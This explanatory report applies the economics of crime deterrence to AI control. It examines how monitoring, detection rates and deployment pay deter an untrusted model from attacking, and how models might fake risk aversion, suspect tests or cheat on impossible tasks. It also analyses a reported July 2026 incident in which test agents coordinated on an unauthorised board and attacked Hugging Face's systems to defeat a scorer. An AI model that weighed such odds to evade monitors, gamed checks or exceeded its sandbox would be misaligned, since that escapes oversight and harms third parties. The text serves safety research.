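A developer who wants to deter attacks can catch more of them or give the model more to lose. Governments face a similar choice between more police and longer sentences, and economists have inferred offenders' attitudes to risk from how they respond to each. Offenders seem to respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a harsher punishment. Many economists have concluded from this that offenders are risk-seeking, but that doesn't follow if offenders lose their gains when caught, as an untrusted model usually would.

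### Becker's test

The inference comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper first published in 1968 that introduced a formal economic approach to crime. Gary Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if it has a higher expected utility than anything else he could do with his time. Let Y be the offender's income including the proceeds of the crime, f the punishment expressed in money, and p the probability of conviction. The expected utility of the offence is

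EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

Suppose the fine is 50 and the chance of conviction is 20%. Increasing either one by a tenth, to a fine of 55 or a chance of 22%, raises the average punishment from 10 to 11. A risk-averse offender dislikes the higher fine more, because the possible loss is larger, though less likely, than with the higher chance of conviction. With the CARA curves from the earlier examples, raising the chance of conviction adds 10% to the expected loss of utility for every offender. Raising the fine adds 31% for the risk-averse offender (α = 0.05), 10% for the risk-neutral one and only 2% for the risk-seeking one (α = −0.05).

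In general, a small percentage rise in p reduces expected utility more than an equal percentage rise in f if

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f).

The left side is the average slope of the utility curve between Y − f and Y, and the right side is the slope at Y − f. A risk-seeking offender's curve gets steeper as income rises, so the average slope is greater than the slope at Y − f, and p has the larger effect. A risk-averse offender's curve gets flatter, so f has the larger effect.

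Becker concluded from this that if offenders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, and punishments cost society something, the state does best to catch almost none of them and punish those few very severely, because catching people is expensive. The secure $500 wage, which made a 1% detection rate sufficient for a risk-averse model, works the same way, but it would fail with a risk-seeking model. Becker also noted that risk-seeking offenders earn less from crime, at the margin, than they could from safer legal work. The risk-seeking model in the running example is an extreme case, since it would give up 10 sure units for a 1% chance of 100.

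### When the monitor takes away the gain

Becker's offender keeps the proceeds of the crime even if he is convicted. Klick and Mungan (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences*, showed that the test depends on this assumption. If b is the benefit of the crime, s the fine, and a the share of the benefit that the offender loses when caught, a risk-neutral offender expects to gain

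b − pab − ps.

A higher p now makes him more likely both to pay the fine and to lose the benefit, while a higher fine only raises the amount he pays if caught. A risk-neutral offender therefore responds more to p than to the fine whenever a is above zero, and so do some risk-averse offenders. Klick and Mungan found the same for crimes that the police interrupt, provided that whatever makes punishment more likely also makes the crime less likely to succeed.

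If a monitor stops an attack before it takes effect, the AI loses the whole benefit. Becker's original model fits better when an audit discovers the attack only after the AI has gained the benefit.

In the running example, the model gets 0 if it is caught, 100 if its attack succeeds, and D if it complies. If the monitor catches a share d of attacks, and we set u(0) to 0, the advantage of attacking over complying is

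(1 − d)u(100) − u(D).

The developer can reduce this by raising d or D. The table below compares small, equal percentage increases in the two, starting with D at 10 and d at the rate that leaves each model indifferent:

| Attitude to risk | Starting detection rate | Effect of more detection, relative to more deployment value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (α = 0.05) | 60% | 2 times as large |
| Risk-neutral | 90% | 9 times as large |
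| Risk-seeking (α = −0.05) | 99.6% | 178 times as large |

Becker's test would classify all three models as risk-seeking, but they still fall in the order his theory predicts. The advantage of detection over a larger loss is greatest against the risk-seeking model and smallest against the risk-averse one. Doubling the deployment value to 20 units would cut the detection rate needed from 60% to 36% for the risk-averse model, but only from 99.6% to 98.8% for the risk-seeking one.

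For a CARA model that could win a very large prize, the ratio in the last column is 1/(αD). Raising the deployment value therefore matters more than raising detection by the same percentage only if αD is above 1. For the model with α = 0.01 and the $500 wage, αD is 5, so raising its pay has five times the effect of raising detection by the same percentage.

### Evidence from offenders

Becker cited two early studies, by Smigel and Ehrlich, that compared seven felonies across American states. Both usually found that the probability of conviction had a larger effect than the punishment. Grogger (1991), in *Certainty vs. Severity of Punishment*, instead used the individual criminal and employment histories of a large sample of young men who had been arrested, so he could separate the effect of deterrence from the effects of jobs and of keeping offenders locked up.

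Block and Gerety (1995), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions*, compared students and prisoners in laboratory experiments with monetary penalties. The prisoners were just as good at judging their financial interest, but the two groups differed significantly in how they responded to the certainty and severity of punishment. Klick and Mungan count both this experiment and Grogger's study as evidence that offenders respond more to certainty than to severity. They also cite Lee and McCrary's estimate that crime was sometimes ten times as responsive to the chance of arrest as to the expected length of a sentence. However, a 2012 experiment by Lana Friesen suggested that severity has the stronger effect, and she criticised both Grogger's study and Block and Gerety's.

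In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin accepts the general finding but narrows it to the certainty of apprehension, which he concludes deters crime more effectively than the severity of the consequences that follow. Becker's p combines arrest with conviction, so it can't separate the effects of each.

The evidence that harsher punishment doesn't deter crime is weaker than the evidence that more certain punishment does. Klick and Mungan point out that large, sudden changes in punishment are rarer than changes in police numbers, so researchers have had fewer chances to detect an effect. One such change was California's Three Strikes law, which greatly increased sentences for repeat offenders. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, estimated that the law reduced participation in crime by 20% among people facing a second strike and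 28% among those facing a third.

But the law also narrowed the gap between the penalties for minor and serious crimes, and Iyengar found that those who still offended shifted towards more serious crimes. The same problem arises in the simple monitoring game, where a model loses its whole deployment value however small its attack. Once it has decided to attack, it has no reason to keep the attack small unless small attacks are harder to detect. A developer who pays her models could avoid this by withholding only part of their pay when the misconduct is minor.

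Qian and colleagues give criminals as an example of risk-seeking attackers, citing Becker, Grogger, and Block and Gerety. But thieves who respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity aren't necessarily risk-seeking, because getting caught can also mean giving back what they stole. Klick and Mungan suggest testing this by comparing types of theft. If forfeiture explains the response, extra police should reduce thefts of goods that take time to sell more than thefts of cash. If thieves like risk instead, there should be no such difference. A developer could similarly compare a model's response to detection in tests where it keeps its gains after being caught and tests where it loses them.

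### Estimates for terrorist groups

The claim that terrorist groups are risk-averse, which motivated the robust strategy of Qian and colleagues, also has little support. *The Preferred Risk habitat of AL-QA`Ida Terrorists* (Phillips, 2010), one of the studies they cite, examined al-Qaeda's attacks from 1998 to 2007. Bombings and armed assaults made up more than 85% of them, and the number of deaths varies to a similar degree with both methods. Phillips measured how widely the group's methods differed in this variability and got about 101, compared with averages of 203 and 224 for two sets of ten randomly chosen mixes of methods.

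This suggests that al-Qaeda did not choose its methods at random, but a group might specialise because of its skills and equipment rather than its attitude to risk. Al-Qaeda also switched at times to methods with very different variability, most obviously on 11 September 2001. Phillips did not estimate risk aversion in this study, and the risk he measured was variation in the number of deaths, whereas a monitor changes the chance of getting caught.

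A later study, *The end of Al-qa´ida* (Phillips, 2013), estimates the group's coefficient of relative risk aversion at 0.56, on a scale where 0 is risk-neutral and 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility. If we apply a constant coefficient of 0.56 to the running example, the attack threshold is about 36%, close to that of the risk-averse CARA model. But if success is worth 1,000 units instead of 100, the threshold falls to 13%, while the CARA threshold hardly changes. So even if an attacker is correctly found to be risk-averse, a very large prize may still tempt it.

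Other evidence shows only that terrorists think about risk. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, drew on more than 80 terrorist autobiographies and concluded that terrorists weigh security and risk continuously and rationally. This sample may not be representative, because terrorists who survive to write an autobiography may well have been more careful than most terrorists.

### Delay, misjudgement and losses

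Besides forfeiture, discounting the future could make offenders respond more to certainty than to severity, even if they don't like risk. If an offender discounts at 20% a year, adding a year to a ten-year sentence makes the punishment only about 3% worse for him, because the extra year comes last. Raising the chance of conviction by a tenth makes the expected punishment 10% worse. Klick and Mungan cite work by Block and Lind, who showed that such a person can be risk-averse about money and appear risk-seeking about prison.

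An untrusted model that discounts the future would behave similarly. If caught, it would lose future months of use, but promising it more months at the end would hardly raise its threshold.

Offenders may also misjudge their chances of getting caught. Suppose an offender with a straight utility curve treats a probability p of getting caught as if it were p². Raising p by a tenth then increases the expected fine he perceives by 21%, while raising the fine by a tenth increases it by 10%. He would look risk-seeking on Becker's test because he underestimates his chance of getting caught.

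Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, offers another explanation. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. They tend to be risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Phillips and Pohl (2014) used the theory in *Prospect Theory and Terrorist Choice* to work out how terrorists might rank methods of attack.

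If the pain of a loss grows with the square root of its size, for example, a fine that is 10% larger feels only about 5% worse. Raising fines would then deter crime less than making more arrests would, even among people who avoid risk when they stand to gain.

### A model that expects to be replaced

Prospect theory makes a distinctive prediction about a model whose developer plans to replace it. Suppose the model receives 5 units in retirement if it complies, 10 units if it attacks successfully and stays in use, and nothing if it is caught. A risk-neutral model attacks if its chance of success is above 50%.

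Now suppose that the model values gains and losses by their square roots and gives losses double weight. Its threshold depends on what it treats as normal:

| Reference point | How retirement looks | Attack threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in use (10 units) | A loss of 5 | 29% |
| Retirement (5 units) | No change | 67% |
| Nothing (0 units) | A gain of 5 | 71% |

A model that still counts on staying in use gambles to avoid a sure loss, so the monitor has to catch about 71% of attacks to deter it. With the same payoffs, catching 33% is enough once the model regards retirement as normal. If models behaved like this, developers should tell them about retirement from the start rather than announce it suddenly.

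If retirement brings nothing, the reference point makes no difference, because the model then has nothing to lose.

### How far the human evidence applies to AI

The arithmetic of deterrence applies to any agent that maximises expected utility, but the effects measured in people do not transfer directly to AI models. When a city hires more police, crime falls gradually because people are deterred at different levels of risk, so the change deters only some of them. Copies of one AI model in the same situation may all have the same threshold. For the risk-neutral model in the running example, raising detection from 80% to 88% would deter no copies, while raising it from 88% to 91% would deter all of them. A developer who saw no effect from the first improvement could wrongly conclude that detection doesn't work.

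Having many copies also changes what a model risks by getting caught. Suppose 50 copies attack independently, the monitor has only a 5% chance of catching each one, and the developer withdraws every copy if one is caught. The chance that none is caught is about 8%, so a model that cares about all its copies has good reason to hold back. But if a single success is enough to achieve the model's goal, having more copies helps the attacker. Even if the monitor catches 95% of attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 simultaneous attempts succeeds.

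Prospect theory is harder to apply to AI models. People often compare outcomes with what they already have, but it isn't clear what a model would use as its reference point. It might use its present deployment, a promise from its developer or a description in its instructions. If the wording of a task can change the reference point, a model could look cautious in one test and reckless in another with the same payoffs.

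Training makes the human evidence even less useful. A developer shapes her model's attitude to risk, sometimes without intending to, whereas an experimenter who studies prisoners did not create their attitudes. If the developer retrains a model after catching it, an earlier estimate of its attitude to risk may no longer hold, so she would have to measure it again.

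## Whether language models have stable attitudes to risk

A developer can test a model's attitude to risk far more often than an economist can test a prisoner's. She can offer it the same gamble thousands of times, reword it or raise the stakes, and see whether its choices change. If they follow a stable pattern, she might be able to predict how much monitoring would deter the model. Recent models choose very consistently between simple gambles, but they seem to do so by calculating average payoffs, and it is unclear whether they would treat a chance to attack the same way.

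### Measuring attitudes to risk

Most tests offer a choice between a lottery and a series of sure amounts. In the token test described earlier, Mikaelson and colleagues gave the model each choice between the coin flip and a sure amount 50 times. A risk-neutral model's certainty equivalent measures about 9.5 tokens rather than 10, presumably because the model chooses the flip over a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10, which equals the flip's average payoff.

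Mikaelson and colleagues call a model stable if irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options, do not affect its answers. They call it consistent if its attitude also stays the same under changes that might matter, such as higher stakes. It is hard to attribute any attitude to an unstable model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) makes this point about choices between sooner and later rewards, arguing that a model that changes its choice when the options swap places is responding only to how the question is presented. Inconsistency may be reasonable, since even an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) looks more cautious at higher stakes.

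### Steadier answers

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 models whether they were risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and then how much of $10 they would put into an investment with an even chance of doubling or disappearing. Most leaned towards caution. Models that called themselves more risk-loving also invested more, even when the sums were 10 or 50 times larger, and the researchers concluded that models have stable risk preferences. The models did keep roughly the same order relative to each other, but this doesn't show that any one model would give the same answer if the question were reworded.

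The same study found that ordinary safety training can change a model's attitude to risk by accident. After the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be harmless, helpful and honest, 98% of its answers to the direct question were risk-averse. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) extended the work to 50 models and estimated that a 10% higher ethics score goes with a 2% to 8% smaller appetite for risk.

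In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), researchers asked two OpenAI models to answer lottery questions as survey respondents would. GPT-4o was more risk-averse than o1-mini. The models' answers showed different risk attitudes from the real respondents' with both English and Chinese prompts, and the gap was larger with Chinese. Because the models were imitating people, these results are weak evidence about any risk attitudes of their own.

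Mikaelson and colleagues tested newer models much more thoroughly. They changed the order of the options, showed the sure amounts together or one at a time, and reworded the question in 37 ways without changing its meaning. The next table gives the results in tokens, where a larger number means a less stable model. The rewording column leaves out the most variable fifth of the results.

| Model | Spread across repeats | Shift from option order | Shift from showing amounts together or separately | Shift from rewording |
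|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its own figures show the opposite.

Older models were less steady and more cautious. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is practically risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that models became steadier and less cautious for the same reason. A model that calculates each option's average payoff and picks the larger one will give the same answer regardless of the question's wording. In support of this, older models came closer to risk neutrality when the format made the calculation easier, such as by letting them reason before answering.

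The older models could usually calculate the average too, but they more often chose against it because of the story around the gamble. Among replies that chose the higher average, 35% of GPT-4o's ignored the story altogether, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's. So consistent answers may reflect a habit of doing arithmetic when a question contains numbers. A model deciding whether to attack would have to estimate the probabilities and payoffs itself, and might not decide by calculating the average.

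### Where steady models change their minds

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly stable in the token test, yet its attitude changed with the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues offered dollar gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average value. They raised that average from $10 to $10 million and recorded how much of it each model would give up for certainty:

| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
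|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

None of these models behaves like the CARA agents in the earlier examples. A CARA agent that gave up 5% at $10 would give up about 48% at $1,000, close to the maximum of 50%. The models become more cautious as the stakes rise, but far too slowly for a small secure wage to outweigh a chance at an enormous prize, as it could for a CARA agent.

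Opus 5 also valued the token gamble differently depending on who would benefit, at 9.1 when it chose for itself, 8.0 for a person and 9.5 for another AI system. The valuations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did not depend on the beneficiary. After the models were told that their tokens would determine something of value, such as extra computing power, 18 of the 20 reliable changes were towards caution.

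The models' caution was very steady when a scenario attached a definite consequence to the bad outcome, such as the closure of a bridge. Rewording these scenarios hardly affected the models' choices, but it had several times as much effect when there was no such consequence. A clear penalty for getting caught might also steady a model's choices, although the researchers did not test that.

Claude Opus 5.5, a later model than Opus 5, often refused to answer. It refused every question about its own tokens, and it refused 89% of the questions about its autonomy when the gamble came first but only 1% when the sure option came first. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 requests. A risk profile of one model can therefore be useless for its successor, and anyone who counted refusals as caution would be measuring how the model reacted to the wording of the question.

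### Training on small gambles and testing on huge ones

A developer who wants to pay models for complying needs them to stay cautious when the potential gain is enormous, but can't train them on real opportunities to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) asked whether caution learned on small gambles would carry over to much larger ones.

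Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B. The training gambles had prizes of up to $100, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would give it. They then tested the model on much larger gambles, up to 98 orders of magnitude beyond the training range. Since no economy contains that many dollars, they told the model to treat the largest sums as amounts of resources.

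Each test question offered a smaller, more likely prize, which the researchers called "cooperate", and a far larger but less likely one, which they called "rebel". The model only had to choose between gambles. In a medium-stakes question that Dhoot and colleagues reproduce, it has $70,000 in the bank. The first option gives it an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and the second a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble fails, it loses everything. The second option is worth about $665,000 more on average, but the target agent chooses the first because it cuts the chance of ruin from 22% to 14%.

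Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always chose to rebel at the highest stakes. The results for each method, with the training details that Dhoot and colleagues give, were as follows:

| Method | What the researchers did | Share of "cooperate" choices |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trained the model on 1,000 worked answers from the target agent | About 70% |
| Tie training | Did the same, but replaced 300 questions with ones in which two or three options tied for best | About 70% |
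| Direct preference optimisation | Used 600 pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the cautious one | 52% |
| Activation steering | Shifted the model's internal activity as it answered, without retraining it | 39% |

A conference abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports slightly different rates for the three kinds of training (65%, 67% and 46%). It also reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models but better on Llama.

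Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta. The learned caution partly carried over to gambles over computing time, lives saved and money for a user. They separately trained a reward model, which scores answers for use in training. It ranked suitably cautious reasoning above both risk-neutral and over-cautious reasoning 99.6% of the time, although recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

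These are large improvements from 2%, but even the best models chose to rebel in about a third of cases. If a model cooperated 70% of the time and each choice was independent, it would cooperate ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say that the caution isn't consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe, and that making it so is an open problem.

The test is also easier than it looks, because once the sums are large enough, the target agent only has to pick the option with the smaller chance of ruin. A model could learn that rule without acquiring anything like a CARA utility curve, and the rule might fail if the question were posed differently.

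Dhoot and colleagues tested this possibility on four newer models. They repeated the training methods and compared them with character training, in which a model learns to answer as it would if its instructions described it as a risk-averse agent. For character training they used 960 open-ended situations and left out the numerical menus that appear in the test. They then hid the decision inside a longer task, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", asked the model to divide a budget as it chose, or had it act through a software tool.

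The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly on 90% and 95% of these altered questions, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the menus. Without the menu, models trained on it often answered in the old format and put the whole budget into the gamble. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well as character training or better. The character-trained version of the largest Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

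Character training had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. This matters for deterrence because a model that cares less about later rewards has less to lose from being caught. The training could therefore lower deployment value while raising risk aversion.

Studies disagree on which method is best for changing a model's risk attitudes. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found that direct preference optimisation changed them more strongly than supervised fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* also found that the effects of prompt instructions mostly disappeared on unfamiliar questions, while the effects of further training lasted. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) got better results from activation steering by deriving the adjustment from the model's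 own choices. Being able to change a model's risk attitude this easily is useful to developers, but later training for another purpose could change it again.

### Varying the chance of getting caught

Choices between lotteries are an indirect way to estimate an attack threshold. Researchers could instead tempt a model to break a rule, tell it the probability of being caught, and find the probability at which it stops breaking the rule. They would also have to vary the stakes to separate risk aversion from a high deployment value.

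*Truthgate* (2026) describes experiments that come close to this. The researchers gave coding agents tasks that could not be completed honestly, recorded which agents cheated, and examined the effect of a notice about monitoring. The agents based on Claude Sonnet cheated far more than those based on two other models. An AI judge caught all 55 cheats that the agents came up with on their own, even when it read only their final reports. With the full record, it wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. A set of simple automatic rules caught 27 of the 55 cheats.

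Impossible tasks often provoke cheating, but they don't measure attitudes to risk well. An agent that works honestly is certain to fail, so if it cares only about passing, it has nothing to lose by cheating, whatever its attitude to risk. To find the chance of detection at which an agent stops cheating, researchers would need to offer a reward for honest work that the agent could lose by cheating, and then vary the stated chance of detection. Telling the agent only that it is monitored can show that this awareness affects its behaviour, but can't show how likely detection must be before it stops cheating.

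Even then, a model might not act sensibly on the figures. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told six models how many points they would get for a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and a refusal scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Telling the models the scores improved their results when the penalty for mistakes was large but not when it was small, and the researchers concluded that the models behaved irrationally in both situations. They suspected that the models struggled to combine several skills. A model that ignores a stated detection rate of 95% may therefore be bad at using probabilities rather than risk-seeking.

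### Caution or suspicion

A model may also disbelieve the stated rate because it suspects a test. Suppose it thinks there is a probability t that its opportunity is staged, in which case an attack is certain to fail and cost it its deployment value. If the stated chance of success is p, the model puts its real chance at (1 − t)p, and it attacks only if this exceeds its threshold v. To an observer who knows only the stated chance, its threshold appears to be

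v / (1 − t).

For the three models in the running example, the apparent thresholds are as follows:

| Belief that the opportunity is a test | Risk-averse (α = 0.05) | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking (α = −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 79% | 20% | 0.9% |
| 75% | Never attacks | 40% | 1.8% |
| 95% | Never attacks | Never attacks | 8.8% |

A risk-neutral model that is 75% sure it is being tested looks just like a risk-averse model that suspects nothing. A developer who mistook this caution for risk aversion might decide that catching 70% of attacks was enough. But once the model was sure that an opportunity was real, it would attack with the remaining 30% chance of success, because it needs only a 10% chance.

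Raising the prize can help distinguish a risk-averse model from a risk-neutral one that suspects a test, because it lowers the risk-neutral model's threshold much more. This works only if the larger prize doesn't make the model more suspicious. If success were worth 1,000 units instead of 100 and the risk-neutral model's suspicion rose from 75% to 97.5%, its apparent threshold would remain at 40%. Suspicion is quite likely to rise, because a surprisingly good opportunity might look like a test.

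Comparing forbidden gambles with permitted ones is probably more informative. A model loses nothing by being watched while it chooses between two permitted rewards. If it takes good permitted bets but turns down forbidden ones at the same odds, general risk aversion is a poor explanation. The model may treat the forbidden bets as likely traps, or it may simply tend to follow the rule.

### From test answers to a misaligned model

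All these measurements come from models with no known plan to seize power, and most involve imaginary rewards. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that what models say they would do correlates only weakly with what they do when acting as agents. The lotteries in Mikaelson and colleagues' own study all had even odds, so they did not test small chances of an enormous gain or loss, which matter most in a takeover attempt.

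A model's situation can also produce behaviour that looks like an attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* shows that the threat of having to stop when resources run out can lead agents to make risk-averse or risk-seeking choices. Suppose an agent needs 10 tokens to keep running. If it has 15, it has reason to refuse a bet that might lose it 6, but if it has only 5, it has reason to take almost any bet that could bring it up to 10. Testing a model when it expects to stay in use may therefore poorly predict how it will behave when its developer is about to replace it.

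A scheming model could also fake caution. If its developer deploys only models that seem risk-averse, a risk-neutral schemer has a strong incentive to give the answers the developer wants, and it loses nothing by doing so when the money is imaginary. Small real prizes would barely deter it. An agent with α = 0.01 values an even chance of $100 at about $38, so a risk-neutral model that imitates it gives up at most $12 per choice, or $12,000 over a thousand such choices. If a successful attack would be worth $1 billion to the model, the pretence is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 1 in 80,000.

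Larger real prizes would make it more expensive for a model to fake risk aversion, without necessarily costing the developer much. An agent with α = 0.01 values an even chance of $20,000 at only about $69, so it would take a sure $70 instead. A risk-neutral model imitating that agent would also have to take the $70, which would cost the developer $70 and the model $9,930 on average. But the model has to believe that the developer would pay the $20,000. If it was sure of the $70 but saw less than a 0.7% chance that the developer would honour the larger prize, a risk-neutral model would take the $70 even without faking, and its distrust would look like risk aversion.

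## What the July 2026 Hugging Face attack shows about fear of detection

Most of the tests described so far involved imaginary rewards, but in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked the real computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their developer, OpenAI, was testing their hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working under reduced safeguards, and the main model involved was one OpenAI used only for internal research.

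Agents that saw little danger of getting caught would have carried out the attack whatever their attitude to risk, so it doesn't prove that these agents liked taking risks.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI let three investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study the agents' records. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had argued that risk-seeking models might be safer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The published timeline covers 1,206 agents and lists an attack start time for 684 of them, although its summary puts the number of attackers at 688.

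Each agent had to break into a piece of software in a specified way and retrieve some data as proof. Many of these tasks were impossible (30% to 40%, according to the benchmark's designers). Agents on the board soon worked out the correct answers by other means, but they expected to fail because they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent got its answer.

The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several:

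| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100.

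OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack did not improve their scores.

### When attacking is worthwhile

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) analyses the agents' decision as a mean field game, in which many interchangeable agents respond to the group as a whole rather than to particular individuals.

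Each agent already has the correct answer. It scores 1 if the scorer accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Let π be the agent's estimate of the probability that the scorer checks how the agent got the answer. If the agent does nothing more, its expected score is 1 − π.

If the AI attacks, it may find a way to make its answer look legitimate, at a rate ψ. Its expected score would then rise by π, from 1 − π to 1. But it also expects to be caught and stopped at a rate η, the perceived hazard, and would then lose its existing expected score of 1 − π.

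An attack may also help to find a method that works for everyone. Here a measures how much each attacker contributes to finding one, M is the largest number of agents on the board at any time, and ε is the weight an agent gives to the others' benefit. Attacking can be worthwhile only if

π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η,

which rearranges to

π > η / (η + ψ + εaM).

Graber proves that no agent attacks if its belief in the check is at or below this level.

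Without the group term, this is the same rule as in the simple monitoring game. An agent that keeps attacking until it succeeds or gets caught has a ψ/(ψ + η) chance of success. It attacks if that chance is greater than 1 − π, the value of holding back.

Suppose η is 1, ψ is 3 and εaM is 1 (only the ratios matter). The agent attacks if it is more than 1/5, or 20%, sure that the scorer checks. If the perceived hazard doubles to 2, the threshold rises to 2/6, or 33%. This deters an agent that is 30% sure, but not one that is 40% sure. The more firmly an agent believes in the check, the greater the hazard needed to deter it:

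| Belief that the scorer checks | Perceived hazard needed to deter the agent |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 |
| 33% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 36 |
| 99% | 396 |

Graber's simulations of an invented population show how abruptly behaviour can change. When agents were 40% sure of the check, all attacked at a hazard of 0.5 and none at a hazard of 1. When they were 60% sure, all attacked at a hazard of 1 and none at a hazard of 4.

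### Why belief in checking encouraged attacks

In the monitoring and inspection games, a model that believes the checks are real has less reason to attack, because a check might catch the attack. The agents in July, however, expected a check on answers they had already obtained improperly, and they attacked to try to get past it.

In Graber's model, a stronger belief that there is a check increases what a successful attack would gain, π, and reduces what the agent would lose by getting caught, 1 − π. An agent that is certain there is a check expects to score 0 anyway, so no finite hazard deters it if an attack has any chance of helping. If it is certain there is no check, it never attacks, because it already expects to pass.

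Developers could therefore prevent such attacks by convincing agents that nobody checks for cheating, but Graber points out that this would make the evaluation useless. Graber prefers to put the evidence beyond the agents' reach. An attack then can't improve an agent's score, so any perceived risk, however small, is enough to deter the agent, unless it is completely certain that the check will happen.

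Belief in the check can still discourage an agent from cheating in the first place. In the model, an agent that can solve its task honestly scores 1 if it stays away from the message board, but its expected score falls to 1 − π if it reads the board and sees the improper answer. An agent with an impossible task scores 0 if it stays away, so it has a reason to look. This fits the OpenAI figures that Graber cites, in which 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 (out of 898) that no model had ever solved.

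So the same belief can deter an honest agent from cheating but give an agent that has already cheated a reason to attack. A developer could weaken that reason by letting agents report an impossible task or admit a mistake without automatically failing.

### What the attack reveals about attitudes to risk

Graber assumes that agents maximise their expected score. Since each agent either passes or fails, its attitude to risk makes no difference, as in the earlier case of an AI with nothing to lose. The credit for helping others could complicate this, but the version of Graber's model that best reproduces the attack leaves it out. We therefore can't infer whether the agents liked risk from the model's ability to explain the attack.

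Their attitude to risk would matter if they thought getting caught was worse than failing the task. Suppose passing is worth 100 units to an agent, failing 10 and getting caught 0, and it is 80% sure that the scorer checks. Holding back then gives it an 80% chance of 10 units and a 20% chance of 100. With the utility curves from the earlier examples, it attacks if its chance of success is above these levels:

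| Attitude to risk | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse (α = 0.05) | 52% |
| Risk-neutral | 28% |
| Risk-seeking (α = −0.05) | 20% |

If all three agents thought they had a 95% chance of success, they would all attack. An observer could rule out the risk-averse curve only if she knew that the agents had attacked while believing their chance of success was below 52%.

Nobody knows how likely the agents thought they were to be detected. Graber notes that the record gives no way to measure this, and that the risk never materialised. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until 19 July, about a week after activity on the board had died down. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, but METR suspects that an unrelated external process stopped them.

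Only 28 of the 684 attackers, about 4%, stopped attacking more than ten minutes before their run ended. An agent that never sees anyone get caught has little reason to stop, so continuing was not necessarily reckless.

The timing of the attack also has an explanation that doesn't involve risk attitudes. For 32 hours, about 22% of the agents on the board were attacking. The share then rose to about 92% over roughly 13 hours, as a few agents discovered ways to get further into Hugging Face's systems. In the best-fitting version of Graber's model, each of six discoveries doubles ψ while the perceived hazard stays the same, so the belief needed to justify an attack falls from 91% to 14%. Doubling the hazard would have cancelled the effect of only one discovery.

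### What the agents wrote about danger

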